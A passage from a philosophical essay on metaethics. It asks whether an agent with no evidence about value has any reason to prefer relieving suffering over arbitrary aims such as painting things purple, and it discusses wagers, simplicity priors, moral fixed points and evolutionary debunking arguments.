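Without the last column, believing that some things matter would *dominate*, meaning that it would be at least as good in every column and better in one. But in the last column, suffering is good, so a person who cares about preventing it does more damage than a nihilist who has stopped caring about anything.

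Beardsley (2022), in *Can Pascal's Wager Save Morality from Ockham's Razor?*, also doubts Kahane's psychological claim, because someone can hold that nothing matters independently of people's attitudes and still care about justice and suffering. The blog post *Wagers* defends Kahane on this point, giving perhaps a 70 per cent chance that believing in nihilism affects how people act. Even if the belief does affect how people act, an agent with no evidence about value can't tell whether losing its concern for suffering would make its actions worse.

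Beardsley prefers an argument from Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) that doesn't depend on psychology. It concerns *irreducibly normative truths*, which are truths about what we ought to do or believe that can't be restated in purely non-normative terms. If there are such truths, Parfit thought, one of them is that we ought to believe in them. If there are none, there is nothing we ought to believe. So it might be true that we ought to believe in them, but it can't be true that we ought to disbelieve in them.

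In Beardsley's terms, belief *superdominates* disbelief. Believers at best believe what they ought to and at worst hold a neutral belief, while disbelievers at best hold a neutral belief and at worst believe what they ought not to. Beardsley adds the principle that we have at least some reason to do whatever superdominates, and concludes that some normative truths exist.

O'Neill objects that a thorough sceptic wouldn't accept Parfit's claim about what we ought to believe. For all she knows, it would be best for her to spend her life making the world as purple as possible without ever believing in normative truths. If she discovered this early on, she might do well to visit a hypnotist who could make her want to paint things purple and forget why.

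Even if Parfit's argument succeeds, the agent knows only that there are some truths about what it ought to do. It knows no more than before about whether they favour relieving suffering or painting fences.

### Trying to do whatever there is reason to do

O'Neill offers her own wager, about whether to try to comply with any reasons one may have. Her sceptic has no view about whether there are any, or what they would be. The sceptic might have reason to follow the Bible, to make the surface of the earth purple, or never to look at hedgehogs by moonlight. If there are no reasons, neither trying nor not trying has any value. If there are some, O'Neill argues, trying is always more conducive to complying with them. She concludes that only trying could lead to anything of value, and that the sceptic will feel motivated to try.

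O'Neill considers a world where a demon has arranged for things to go better if the sceptic makes no attempt to comply. She argues that the sceptic couldn't choose to make no attempt for a reason, because doing so would itself be an attempt to comply. She infers that the sceptic has no reasons in this world and that it belongs with the worlds where neither option has value.

This deals with the demon, but the wager still requires that trying to comply with one's reasons makes compliance more likely. It might, if the sceptic could learn something about her reasons. If she can't, she has to guess what she has reason to do and act on the guess, and she is as likely to pick something she has reason to avoid as something she has reason to do. Similarly, someone trying hard to hit a dartboard in a dark room has no advantage over someone throwing darts idly, unless they have some idea where the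 board is.

### Other gods and higher stakes

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and offers an infinite reward if God exists. The many-gods objection is that other gods are possible, including one who punishes belief and rewards disbelief. If both gods have some probability of existing, the expected value of belief includes a positive infinity and a negative one, and their sum is undefined.

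Martin Peterson raised the same difficulty for Kahane's wager in 2018. Things could matter in indefinitely many ways, and in some of them a person does worse by believing that things matter. The parallel is even closer for an agent that has to choose what to promote, because every candidate value has an opposite, just as every god who rewards an act has a possible rival who punishes it. Wagering on relieving suffering is no safer than wagering on increasing it if the agent gives both values the same probability.

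Some candidates also involve enormous stakes. Carlsmith considers people who think things matter more if value is an objective feature of reality. He asks whether they should be even more impressed by divine commands, or by a monster at the foundation of all being that claims its commands matter more by a factor of Graham's number, a number far too large to write out in digits.

These candidates cancel with their opposites if the probabilities are exactly equal. But suppose that on one candidate the stakes are a trillion, and the agent gives it a probability 10⁻⁹ higher than its opposite. The difference adds 10¹² × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000 to the expected value of obeying it. A view on which relieving suffering is worth 1 can add at most 1. The agent's choices would then depend on tiny differences in probability between outlandish theories, the differences it is least able to estimate.

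*Wagers* replies that moral theories, unlike gods, don't cancel each other out, because most mainstream ones agree in straightforward cases and disagree only in complicated ones. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant can argue about whether to lie to a murderer, but neither recommends torturing animals for no reason. Kahane similarly suggests that we may assume our present beliefs about value are at least somewhat more likely to be broadly right than wrong.

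If that assumption is justified, the wager favours relieving suffering. Giving slightly more credence to the view that suffering is bad than to the view that it is good makes the expected value of relief positive, at least if the outlandish candidates don't outweigh it. The mainstream theories do agree, but they are theories that people have found convincing. If we reverse every one of them, the reversed theories will agree just as closely that torturing animals is good. Someone who trusts the originals more must think that people's moral convictions have some connection with the truth. Neither O'Neill's sceptic nor an agent that accepts premise 2 assumes this.

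### Does nihilism give acts a value of zero?

In his calculation, Yudkowsky gave every act a value of zero in the case where nothing matters. William MacAskill argued in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013), a reply to Ross, that this is a mistake. If there is no such thing as value, an act's value is undefined rather than zero, just as a number doesn't have a temperature of zero degrees.

This matters because an expected value is a sum, and a sum with an undefined term is itself undefined. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident that relieving suffering is worth 10, and gives nihilism the remaining 1 per cent. The expected value of relief is then 9.9 plus 1 per cent of an undefined value. Any credence in nihilism above zero, however small, therefore leaves every act without an expected value. O'Neill reports that Jeffrey (2022) makes a similar objection to Kahane, denying that a rational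 agent can weigh these undefined values against ordinary ones.

O'Neill answers that dominance reasoning doesn't need the sum. If nothing matters, no option is worse than any other, so an option that is better whenever something does matter still dominates. That is plausible, but it doesn't help an agent that takes opposite value functions seriously, because no option is better on all of them. Such an agent has to weigh its probabilities against one another. Expected value does this, but if MacAskill is right, it can't handle nihilism.

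The agent could calculate expected value using only the hypotheses on which acts have values. This amounts to Ross's policy of leaving nihilism out of deliberation, and it needs a defence because the agent may think nihilism very likely. If the agent has a symmetric prior, the expected value would again be zero.

### Martha's offers

Carlsmith has a different objection to leaving nihilism out. He imagines Martha, an angel who knows the truth about metaethics and offers you a deal. If non-naturalist realism is true, she will give you a hundred dollars. If it is false, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive.

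Suppose you give non-naturalist realism a probability of 1 per cent and nihilism 99 per cent. Someone who counts only the worlds where things matter will ignore the burning, value the deal at 0.01 × $100 = $1, and accept. Carlsmith refuses because the deal almost certainly ends in the burning. Some wagerers reason as though realism were true, so they would expect to win the money even after watching a friend burn. Carlsmith thinks this form of the wager is especially silly.

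The obvious reply is that nobody should be certain that things matter only if non-naturalist realism is true. Carlsmith therefore adds a third possibility, that there are facts about what matters and they are part of the natural world. Martha now lets you press either a red button or a blue one. Pressing red saves one life if non-naturalist realism is true, and pressing blue saves ten if it is false. Otherwise, the button you press does nothing.

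| | Non-naturalist realism (10%) | Things matter in a purely natural world (1%) | Nihilism (89%) | Expected lives saved that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red button | 1 life | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Blue button | 0 | 10 lives | 10 lives, which don't matter | 0.1 |

With these probabilities, the wagerer is indifferent between the buttons, even though the blue button has a 90 per cent chance of saving ten people and the red one has a 10 per cent chance of saving one. If the blue button saved nine people, the wagerer would choose red. If they also believed that everything matters ten times as much under non-naturalist realism, they would choose red even if blue saved 99. Carlsmith would press the blue button even if, when non-naturalist realism is false, it gave only a 50 per cent chance of saving one life.

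Martha's last offer concerns nihilism alone. She pays you a hundred dollars if nihilism is false, and burns you, your family and the children if it is true. By the wagerer's reasoning you should accept, because the burning happens only if nothing matters. Carlsmith still hesitates, and points out that nihilism doesn't prescribe indifference. On a view he calls "indifference-ism", there are facts about how we should respond to things, and they require us to be indifferent to everything. If nihilism is true, there are no such facts, so nothing requires us to feel either indifference or horror at burning children. A nihilist can still care, and most people probably would.

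The wagerer can answer that this kind of caring has no justification, and that the question was what one *should* do. Carlsmith compares this to a court that asks a representative of each possible world whether they should take the deal. The nihilist's representative has to answer that there are no shoulds in their world, so the judge counts no vote against the deal. If the judge had asked what each representative wanted, the nihilist would have begged the court to refuse. Carlsmith sees no good reason to allow only the first question. Realists and those who think value depends on what we care about disagree mainly over whether wanting is enough to guide a choice.

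Under Martha's last offer, an agent gets a hundred dollars if something matters, but the agent and everyone it cares about will burn if nothing does. An agent with a symmetric prior has less reason than most to accept, because even if something matters, the money is as likely to make things worse as better, so its expected value is zero.

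## Before any evidence, is preventing suffering a likelier value than painting things purple?

A wager can't guide an agent that gives every value function the same probability as its opposite. But the agent might have reason to assign unequal probabilities even without evidence. Some value functions may be simpler or less arbitrary than others, and some may not make sense as values.

Comparing suffering with paint raises two questions. One is whether suffering is more likely than colour to matter, for better or worse. The other is whether preventing suffering, if it matters, is good or bad. Let m be the probability that suffering matters, and let d be the probability that preventing it is good, given that it matters. If preventing it is worth +1 when good and −1 when bad, its expected value is

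m × d − m × (1 − d) = m × (2d − 1).

This is zero whenever d is 50 per cent, however large m is. An argument that raises only m can refute premise 5 of the objection, but it cannot break the tie. To do that, the agent needs a reason to move d away from 50 per cent. Finding such a reason is the *direction problem*.

### Simplicity

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. One way to make this precise is to write each hypothesis as a computer program. The length of the shortest program that describes a hypothesis is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, and a *simplicity prior* halves the hypothesis's probability for every extra bit (binary digit) of length. An agent could apply such a prior to value functions.

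Suppose each program takes a complete physical description of the world and returns a number for how good that world is. A program that counts helium atoms only has to find nuclei with two protons. One that measures purple paint has to find surfaces that reflect red and blue light and absorb green. One that adds up suffering has to identify which arrangements of matter are minds and how each one feels. Nobody knows how to write that program, and it would surely be much longer than the other two. If it were just 20 bits longer than the paint program, suffering would start out about a million times less likely than paint to be what matters.

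Simplicity therefore seems to favour purple, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for detecting suffering and none for detecting light, preventing suffering would be the simpler value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that a hypothesis's complexity differs between two languages by at most a constant, but that this constant can be arbitrarily large. They describe which languages are reasonable as a long-standing open problem. In science, enough data can outweigh a bad choice of language. An agent with no evidence about value never gets any data, so its choice of language determines which value it considers likelier.

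Simplicity helps even less in deciding whether suffering should be minimised or maximised. "Minimise suffering" is about as short as "maximise suffering", because a program can reverse any value function by putting a minus sign in front of the result.

Armstrong and Mindermann found the same trouble in inferring what people want from what they do. An observer who sees a woman snatch her hand away from a hot stove could explain this by saying that she dislikes pain and acts sensibly, or that she loves pain and always does the opposite of what would satisfy her. The second explanation only adds one minus sign to her preferences and another to her way of pursuing them, which takes hardly any extra code. Even an observer who could predict everything she will ever do could not use simplicity to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" that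 can't be deduced from observations alone. They are writing about a person's preferences, and what is valuable may be another matter, but a minus sign adds equally little complexity in both cases.

However, two functions that are "about as short" can still differ slightly in length. If the minus sign adds one bit, the function without it starts out twice as probable. In a language that adds up suffering by default, "suffering is good" is then twice as likely as "suffering is bad". This makes d one third, and with m at 60 per cent, relief has an expected value of −0.2. In a language that adds up relief by default, d is two thirds and the expected value is +0.2. A simplicity prior can therefore break the tie, but whoever designs the language decides which way. The agent could insist on a language that uses exactly one bit for the sign of every value function, but it would then be assuming premise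 4 rather than deriving it from simplicity.

It is also unclear why the truth about value should be simple. Physicists trust simple laws partly because simple laws have predicted so much. No value function has a record of successful predictions, and Frankena's list of intrinsic goods is long and untidy.

### Arbitrary lines

Perhaps painting things purple is an unlikely value because it is arbitrary, even though it is simple to describe. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates arbitrary concern with a man who cares about pleasure and pain in all parts of his future except future Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when planning an operation, he will choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be just as bad on Tuesday, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention.

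Parfit considers this *future-Tuesday indifference* irrational, because the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. He makes the same complaint about a man who cares greatly about people within a mile of his home and very little about people farther away. He also makes it about a man who cares half as much about anything more than a year ahead, and so would accept three weeks of pain in 13 months to avoid two weeks in 11 months. Each man draws an arbitrary line based on a purely positional property, one that concerns only when or where something happens.

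An agent could hold value functions to the same standard and give "suffering is bad except on Tuesdays" a lower probability than "suffering is bad". This assumes that value doesn't depend merely on when or where something happens. A realist might doubt that, because if facts about value are brute, nothing guarantees that they are simple.

Even if the assumption is correct, valuing purple passes the test. A fence's colour is part of what the fence is like, and "purple is good" makes no exception for any day or place. Nor does a value function need a sharp, arbitrary boundary between purple and blue. It can score a colour higher the closer it is to some shade of purple, much as it can give more weight to worse pain.

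"Suffering is good" also passes. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 20 per cent each for "suffering is bad" and "suffering is good", and 5 per cent each for the versions that make an exception for Tuesdays. If it rules out the versions with exceptions, the other two views gain equally and d stays at 50 per cent.

Parfit assumes that suffering is bad rather than good when he calls it irrational for the Tuesday man to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason. If suffering were good, the man would be making the right choice by accident, because his operation would produce more of what is valuable on Tuesday than on Wednesday.

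Sharon Street has defended the man. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that disputes her defence, she considers two versions of his story. In one, his preferences change at midnight. He arranges agony for Tuesday and then tries to cancel it when Tuesday comes, almost as if a new agent had taken over his body for the day. In the other, his preferences stay the same all week, and on Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals. Street calls this second man Indy. He stays calm during a Tuesday operation and hardly suffers, so his choice of day looks less irrational.

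The post's author answers that pain must then feel different to Indy on Tuesdays, and Indy may be avoiding suffering like everyone else. To test this, the author imagines offering him a choice between two sessions on a machine that controls his experiences. One will make him suffer intensely on a Tuesday, if necessary by brainwashing him into thinking it is Wednesday, and the other will make him suffer moderately on a Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses the intense suffering, he is as unreasonable as Parfit thought.

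The post's reply seems right about what Parfit's example requires, but it ultimately rests on the intuition that real future-Tuesday indifference is irrational. An agent that accepts premise 2 can't treat that intuition as evidence. Neither side of the dispute considers whether suffering might be good. Street makes Indy look reasonable by showing that he doesn't really suffer, which would be no defence if suffering were the thing to aim for.

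### Wanting a saucer of mud

Some philosophers have argued that certain aims make no sense. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined telling someone "I want a saucer of mud". The other person would probably ask what it is for. If it isn't for anything, they would try to find out what is desirable about it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol of something, or it is delightful in some way. Anscombe thought that without an answer of this kind, we don't understand what it would be to want the mud.

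Philippa Foot made a similar claim about goodness in "Moral Beliefs" (1958). She denied that clasping one's hands could be a good action unless some special background gave it a point. She compared this with pride, which she argued people can feel only about things they see as in some way their own and as some sort of achievement or advantage. Someone who claimed to be proud of the sky, for example, would have to explain how they thought it was connected to them.

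In "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), Warren Quinn described a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn argued that this disposition gives him no reason at all to turn on radios, because he sees nothing good about their being on.

Painting the landscape purple resembles these cases, at least if the painter can't say what is good about it. But an odd aim can easily become intelligible. Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which someone wants there to be parsley on the moon just because they like the idea. Parfit calls this an excellent whim, though he thinks parsley in the sea would be a poor one. A purple landscape might appeal to someone in the same way. But they would probably see the look of it or the fun of the idea as good, and purple would be valuable only as a way of getting these.

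None of the three cases shows that purple couldn't have intrinsic value. Anscombe's example is about what we can understand someone wanting, and Quinn's is about whether a disposition gives its owner reasons. Foot comes closer because she discusses what can count as good, but she too relies on our being unable to see the point of an action. To reach a conclusion about value, we must also assume that if something is valuable, a person could see the point of wanting it. Someone who thinks value depends on our attitudes will find this easy to accept, but a realist need not accept it, because there may be values that no human can appreciate, just as there may be facts of physics that no human can understand.

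If the addition is true, it makes purple less likely to matter and leaves more probability for suffering, which would refute premise 5. It helps much less with the direction problem, because people easily understand the desire for suffering. Some want revenge, some think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and some enjoy watching. Anscombe allowed that even Milton's Satan need not be unintelligible when he says "Evil be thou my good", since he could go on to condemn goodness as slavish and inglorious.

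One could reply that these people want suffering for the sake of something else, such as justice or entertainment, and that wanting it purely for itself is as baffling as wanting mud. Parfit imagines a man who wants to be in great pain at some future time. The man knows that he will intensely dislike the pain and that it won't ease his guilt or benefit him in any other way. Parfit says most of us would believe this desire is irrational. His reason is that it is irrational to want something worth avoiding. An agent can apply that principle to pain only if it already knows that pain is worth avoiding.

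Relieving suffering makes sense to us partly because we think suffering is bad. If the agent sets that belief aside and relieves suffering anyway, it is like Quinn's man, who turns on radios without seeing anything good about doing so.

### Could a morality ignore suffering?

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, develop Foot's idea into a theory that would solve the direction problem if it were correct. They argue that some moral claims are true because of the concepts they contain, just as it is true that bachelors are unmarried. One of these *moral fixed points* is that it is wrong to torture others just because they have inconvenienced you. Another is that there is some moral reason to help those in distress when helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice. On their view, a set of rules that left out too many of the fixed points would not count as a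 morality, even a mistaken one.

They restrict the claim to beings like us in worlds like ours. In a world where people came back to life soon after being killed, killing might not be wrong. The wrongness in most of the fixed points is also *pro tanto*, meaning it counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau give four signs that a claim is a conceptual truth, and they think the fixed points show all of them. Such a claim is necessarily true if true at all, and we can know it just by understanding its concepts. It helps define a subject, so anyone who denied it would seem to have changed the topic. And people who understand it are bewildered when anyone denies it, as they would be if someone denied that sets with the same members are identical.

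Their list doesn't include the claim that suffering is bad, although Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* cites an earlier draft for the view that the badness of pain is a conceptual truth. But the fixed point about helping those in distress is enough to affect the agent's choice. If that fixed point is a conceptual truth, an agent that understands morality doesn't need evidence to know that there is some moral reason to relieve distress. That would refute premises 4 and 5 together. Purple might still have value, since a system could count purple paint as good and remain a morality as long as it kept enough of the fixed points.

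Vavova doubts that morality could be about just anything, such as throwing ourselves off cliffs. If it could, she argues, we would have no idea what morality is about, and so no sense of how likely our moral beliefs are to be wrong. She uses this point against people who argue that evolution has probably misled us, but it also counts against premise 5. An agent that knows nothing about what value is like has no obvious basis for thinking that preventing suffering and painting things purple are *equally* likely to be valuable. It might do better to give neither a definite probability.

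### Do the fixed points survive their critics?

If the fixed points are conceptual truths, anyone who rejects them has failed to grasp a concept or to see what it implies. Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, objects that this is false of *error theorists*, who think that moral claims purport to state facts but that there are no such facts. Error theorists agree with non-naturalists about what moral words mean. Many of them started with ordinary moral intuitions, looked for a theory to make sense of them, and gave up the intuitions when every theory seemed to fail. Philosophers reach surprising conclusions about time and free will in the same way, and nobody accuses them of misunderstanding the words.

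Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, answers that error theorists do grasp the fixed points intuitively but resist acknowledging them because of a theory. He suggests that this resistance may come from intellectual vices, such as a stubborn attachment to theories that posit as few kinds of things as possible. This explains how a competent speaker could reject a conceptual truth, but it assumes that the error theorist's arguments are unsound, which is the point in dispute.

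Evers and Streumer argue in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* (2016) that the moral fixed points are at most conditionally true. In their comparison, a Christian may think that a faith without the claim that God rewards benevolence isn't Christianity, but that can't make the claim true, because God may not exist. It could at most establish that if God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. Similarly, the concept of wrongness may guarantee that if anything is wrong, slaughtering people for fun is wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that anything is wrong. "Unmarried men are bachelors" needs no such condition, because a man only has to be unmarried to be a bachelor.

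Both objections defend someone who thinks that nothing matters, but not someone who thinks that suffering is good. The conditional claim that relief is good if anything is could be enough for the agent. Suppose again that the agent gives nihilism a probability of 90 per cent. If it knows the conditional claim, it gives the other 10 per cent to "relief is good", and the expected value of relief rises from zero to +0.1. Evers and Streumer's weaker claim would therefore justify a wager on relief, provided that nihilism gives every act a value of zero and that nothing else outweighs the reason to help.

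However, another argument from Evers and Streumer brings back the direction problem. They imagine an *anti-moralist*, who has the concept of anti-wrongness in place of wrongness. Anti-wrongness guides his life just as wrongness guides ours, so he avoids anti-wrong acts and blames people who commit them. But in his view, it is a conceptual truth that stopping people from slaughtering others for fun is anti-wrong. If we tell him that people should be guided by wrongness, he can reply that they anti-should be guided by anti-wrongness, and if we call him irrational, he can call us anti-irrational.

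Ordinary non-naturalists can break this deadlock by holding that some acts really are wrong and that none are anti-wrong. The conceptual truths on each side are then only conditional, and which of them applies depends on a further fact about the world. But an agent with no evidence about value has no way to know that fact. If it gives wrongness and anti-wrongness each a 5 per cent chance of being real, the expected value of relieving suffering is zero again.

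Cuneo and Shafer-Landau themselves raise a related worry when they ask why we should follow morality rather than "schmorality", their name for a rival system that leaves out some of the fixed points. They think this is an excellent question but don't try to answer it, and they add that every kind of moral realist faces it. The question is especially pressing for an agent that wants to promote whatever is valuable, since that agent never asked what the word "moral" covers.

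In *How to Define 'Moral Realism'*, Swinburne (2024) compares several definitions of a morally good action. One counts an action as morally good if it is overall important to do. His preferred definition adds that the action must follow from a universal principle belonging to a system that contains almost all of certain fixed points. An agent that accepted this definition could still use the simpler one to ask whether what is morally good is also what is overall important to do.

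The agent might reply that it wants to know what is valuable in the ordinary sense of the word, not what is anti-valuable. If the ordinary sense includes the fixed points, the agent should relieve suffering. But an agent brought up by anti-moralists could reason in the same way and try to increase suffering. Each would be relying on the concept it happened to learn, without any evidence that this concept picks out what really matters.

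## Do our own convictions tell us what is valuable?

Most people are more firmly convinced that suffering is bad than they are of any theory in ethics, and hardly any of them came to believe it by analysing the concept of morality. According to premise 2 of the objection, this conviction is not evidence. Whether that is right depends on how people came to have the conviction.

### When a conviction is evidence

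A conviction supports its own content only if people would be more likely to have it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose an agent starts out giving 50 per cent each to "suffering is bad" and "suffering is good", and then notices a strong conviction in itself that suffering is bad. Let p be the probability that it would have this conviction if suffering were bad, and q the probability that it would have it if suffering were good. By Bayes' theorem, its new probability that suffering is bad is

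0.5 × p / (0.5 × p + 0.5 × q).

If p and q are both 0.9, this is 0.45 / 0.90, so the agent's probability stays at 50 per cent. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, it is 0.45 / 0.75, or 60 per cent. Relief then has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, which breaks the tie.

A conviction, however strong, is evidence for a claim only if agents are more likely to have it when the claim is true than when it is false. If every possible agent would be certain that suffering is bad, whether or not it is, that certainty is not evidence that suffering is bad. But even a faint hunch is evidence if 2 per cent of agents would have it when the claim is true and only 1 per cent when it is false. An agent who thought the claim 50 per cent likely before having the hunch should then think it about 67 per cent likely.

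Agreement among billions of people adds little evidence unless they reached their views independently. Suppose a person has a 90 per cent chance of holding a conviction if it is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false. An agent who starts at even odds should be 60 per cent confident after learning that one person holds it, and about 98 per cent confident after learning that ten people reached it independently. If all ten got it from the same source, the agent should stay at 60 per cent.

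So a lot depends on q, the probability that we would still be convinced that suffering is bad if it were good.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

*Debunking arguments* challenge our convictions about value by trying to show that what caused them gives no support to their truth. The best known is in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which begins with the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to go ahead would soon die. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to survive, to look after their children and to return favours, and hardly anyone thinks that a favour is a reason to harm whoever did it.

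Street supposes that we inherit only rougher tendencies, like a chimpanzee's urge to protect its young, which culture and reflection then shape into such judgements. But different tendencies would have led to different judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, and asks what would follow if they were roughly right.

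Realists then have to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the facts about value. They could say there is no relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might get there, but only by luck. Given how many value systems are possible, she concludes that most of our judgements would probably be wrong.

Alternatively, realists could say that our ancestors survived because they could tell what was valuable. Street calls this the *tracking account* and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that competes with her *adaptive link account*, which says that value judgements helped our ancestors by leading to useful behaviour, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. Parents who feel they should help a crying child will help it, and the child is more likely to live, whether or not its life has any value. Street argues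 that the adaptive link account is simpler and clearer, and that it better explains why we make these value judgements rather than others.

If she is right, p and q are equal. Natural selection would have made us hate pain even if pain were good.

In a lecture handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), Selim Berker finds gaps in the adaptive link account. The account doesn't explain why we evolved to make judgements at all, when bare urges would have had the same effect. It also has trouble with judgements that hardly motivate anyone, such as the judgement that something is permitted but not required. Berker expects the full explanation to be more complicated. But a more complicated explanation would make our convictions evidence only if it included the facts about value, or something that settles those facts.

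Street later generalized the first half of the dilemma, writing in 2011 that "as a purely conceptual matter, the independent normative truth could be anything". If countless things might be worth pursuing, and the forces that shaped us were effectively random with respect to which ones are, we would need extraordinary luck to have ended up valuing the right ones. Defenders of moral fixed points would deny that the truth could be anything, but many realists accept that it could.

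### Can reflection correct a bad start?

People can reason about their values, but Street argues that we can only test a value judgement against other value judgements. If all our value judgements are distorted, so are the ones we use to correct the others. Someone may find that their belief that suffering is bad fits well with their belief that cruelty is wrong, but both could have come from the same evolved aversion.

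The philosopher William FitzPatrick thinks this underestimates reflection. Evolution gave us general mental abilities, which we have since trained to do quantum physics, and we can train them to do ethics too. He says that when we judge that the Taliban wrong girls by denying them an education, we do so because we have grasped what makes it wrong.

In *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, McKay (2023) replies that we can't begin to reflect on whether an act is wrong without some prior notion of what makes acts wrong, and that this notion comes from our evolved tendencies. He imagines a scientist who discovers that his lab assistants have given him bad data. One of them tells him not to worry, because careful reflection will lead him to the right conclusions anyway.

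Natural selection may not have shaped all of our convictions. Russ Shafer-Landau suggests looking for beliefs that bring no reproductive advantage, such as the belief that all people have equal moral worth, and building on those. McKay doubts that this helps. Beliefs also spread through cultures for reasons unrelated to their truth. A religious ban on contraception, for instance, produces more children to bring up in the faith. And accurate faculties usually become common in a species through selection, so we have even less reason to think a faculty is accurate if selection didn't shape it.

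Scarfone (2024) takes a narrower view of the problem in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, comparing everyday moral judgements to folk physics. Most people think they understand how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Trained physicists have moved beyond such hunches, and some theoretical moral judgements may likewise have moved beyond folk ones. Scarfone argues that evolutionary debunking undermines only theories that infer their theoretical judgements merely from folk judgements.

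That would not rule out other theories, but they need some other source of information. Physicists improved on folk physics by doing experiments that could have come out differently. But an agent that accepts premise 2 expects the result of any experiment to be the same regardless of what is valuable.

### Rosie and the envelope

Carlsmith makes the same point without appealing to evolution. Rosie is a robot who wants to make her world as good as possible according to a scoring rule in a sealed envelope. She wakes up in a simulation, and its creator, Eccentric Ed, explains her situation. The envelope is on his desk, outside the simulation. Nobody has opened it or knows what process determined its contents.

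Ed has also given Rosie intuitions about the scoring rule. He chose them by phoning Angela Merkel and asking what reminded her of apple pie, and for some reason her answer led him to pick helium. Rosie therefore feels that there ought to be more helium. In a hundred years Ed will open the envelope and tell her how well she did.

Carlsmith expects her to do badly. She would have had the same feelings about helium whatever was in the envelope, so they are no evidence of what is in it. If she makes her intuitions more consistent, she will only have a more consistent plan for producing helium. Ignoring them and relying on pure logic won't help her much either.

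Rosie's intuitions would not be evidence about what is in the envelope even if its contents could not have been different. The billionth digit of pi could not have been different, but a feeling that it is 9 is no evidence if Ed implanted that feeling after choosing the digit by a method unrelated to pi. Her intuitions would also not be evidence if she was bound to have them, say because the simulation only runs with robots that love helium. Even if the envelope did favour helium, her intuitions would be right by luck, and she would have no reason to expect them to be right.

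In another version of the story, a witch throws a dart at the periodic table. She writes a rule in the envelope that favours whichever element the dart hits, and makes Merkel associate that element with apple pie. If Rosie knows this, her intuitions are excellent evidence of what the rule favours. The envelope still hasn't affected her, but she would love helium only if the rule favoured it.

Carlsmith thinks that non-naturalist realists are in Rosie's position without the witch. Most of them hold that facts about value have no effects in the natural world. Our convictions would then come from genes, parents, books and other natural causes, none of which the facts about value have ever affected. If eating bricks became good instead of happiness, he says, we wouldn't notice. There is also no equivalent of the witch on this view, because no natural event or god determines both what is intrinsically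 good and what we believe about it.

Evolution is just one way of filling in the story. If our values were entirely cultural, we would be no better off.

### Enoch's third factor

David Enoch accepts that facts about value neither cause our beliefs about value nor depend on them. His *third-factor explanation* links the two through survival. He argues that natural selection gave us beliefs that favour survival, or whatever else it promotes, and that survival is at least somewhat good, which would explain why many of our beliefs about value are roughly true. Robert Nozick suggested something similar in 1981, writing that helping one's children and relatives is ethical for much the same reasons that it spreads one's genes. Other philosophers, such as Knut Skarsaune, give pleasure and pain the role that Enoch gives survival.

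This reply is better than it may look, because it uses only a modest claim about value, which almost everyone accepts, and replaces many separate coincidences with one. If we may assume that survival is good, we can explain how a process not guided by value produced creatures who are often right about it. Enoch admits that "a miracle remains", since it is still lucky that selection favoured something good, but he considers that much luck acceptable.

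Mogensen objects that the proposal "succeeds only in relocating the point at which a coincidence must be posited". We now have to explain why selection happened to favour something valuable, rather than why our beliefs match the facts. Rosie could likewise claim that the envelope happens to favour whatever reminds Merkel of apple pie. Carlsmith adds that starting close to the truth may not be enough. If the envelope favours oxygen, helium is remarkably close, but Rosie has no way to get from helium to oxygen.

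Selection will have convinced us that survival is good whether it is good or bad. Our conviction is therefore equally likely in either case, so an agent without evidence about value gains none from it. Enoch's explanation shows how our convictions could be true, but it doesn't change these probabilities.

Coincidences sometimes happen, and Mogensen suggests elsewhere that realists may be able to accept this one. He compares it to the fine-tuning problem in cosmology, the puzzle of why the constants of physics seem to have just the values that life requires. In his thesis, *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, Mogensen (2014) also argues that the most prominent debunking arguments fail. He thinks a different one succeeds, based on how much of our moral outlook reflects accidents of our ancestry, just as a whale's horizontal tail reflects the ancestry of whales.

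### Can any faculty prove itself reliable?

Perhaps nobody could give Street and Carlsmith the independent evidence they want that moral intuition is reliable. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, argues that we can't show that any basic faculty is reliable without relying on that faculty. We check our eyesight by looking, and we defend induction by pointing out that it has worked so far. If this circularity makes moral intuition untrustworthy, then it also makes perception and reasoning untrustworthy, and we have no knowledge at all.

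Street thinks we have better grounds for trusting perception than for trusting our convictions about value. Someone could argue that there are six chairs in the room, that they see six chairs, and that their eyesight must therefore be good, but this argument would be useless. They could instead argue that creatures bump into solid objects, eat some and are eaten by others, so the creatures that could detect such objects left more offspring. This second argument also depends on perception, but Street thinks it still gives us some reason to trust our eyes. She thinks third-factor explanations are like the argument about the chairs.

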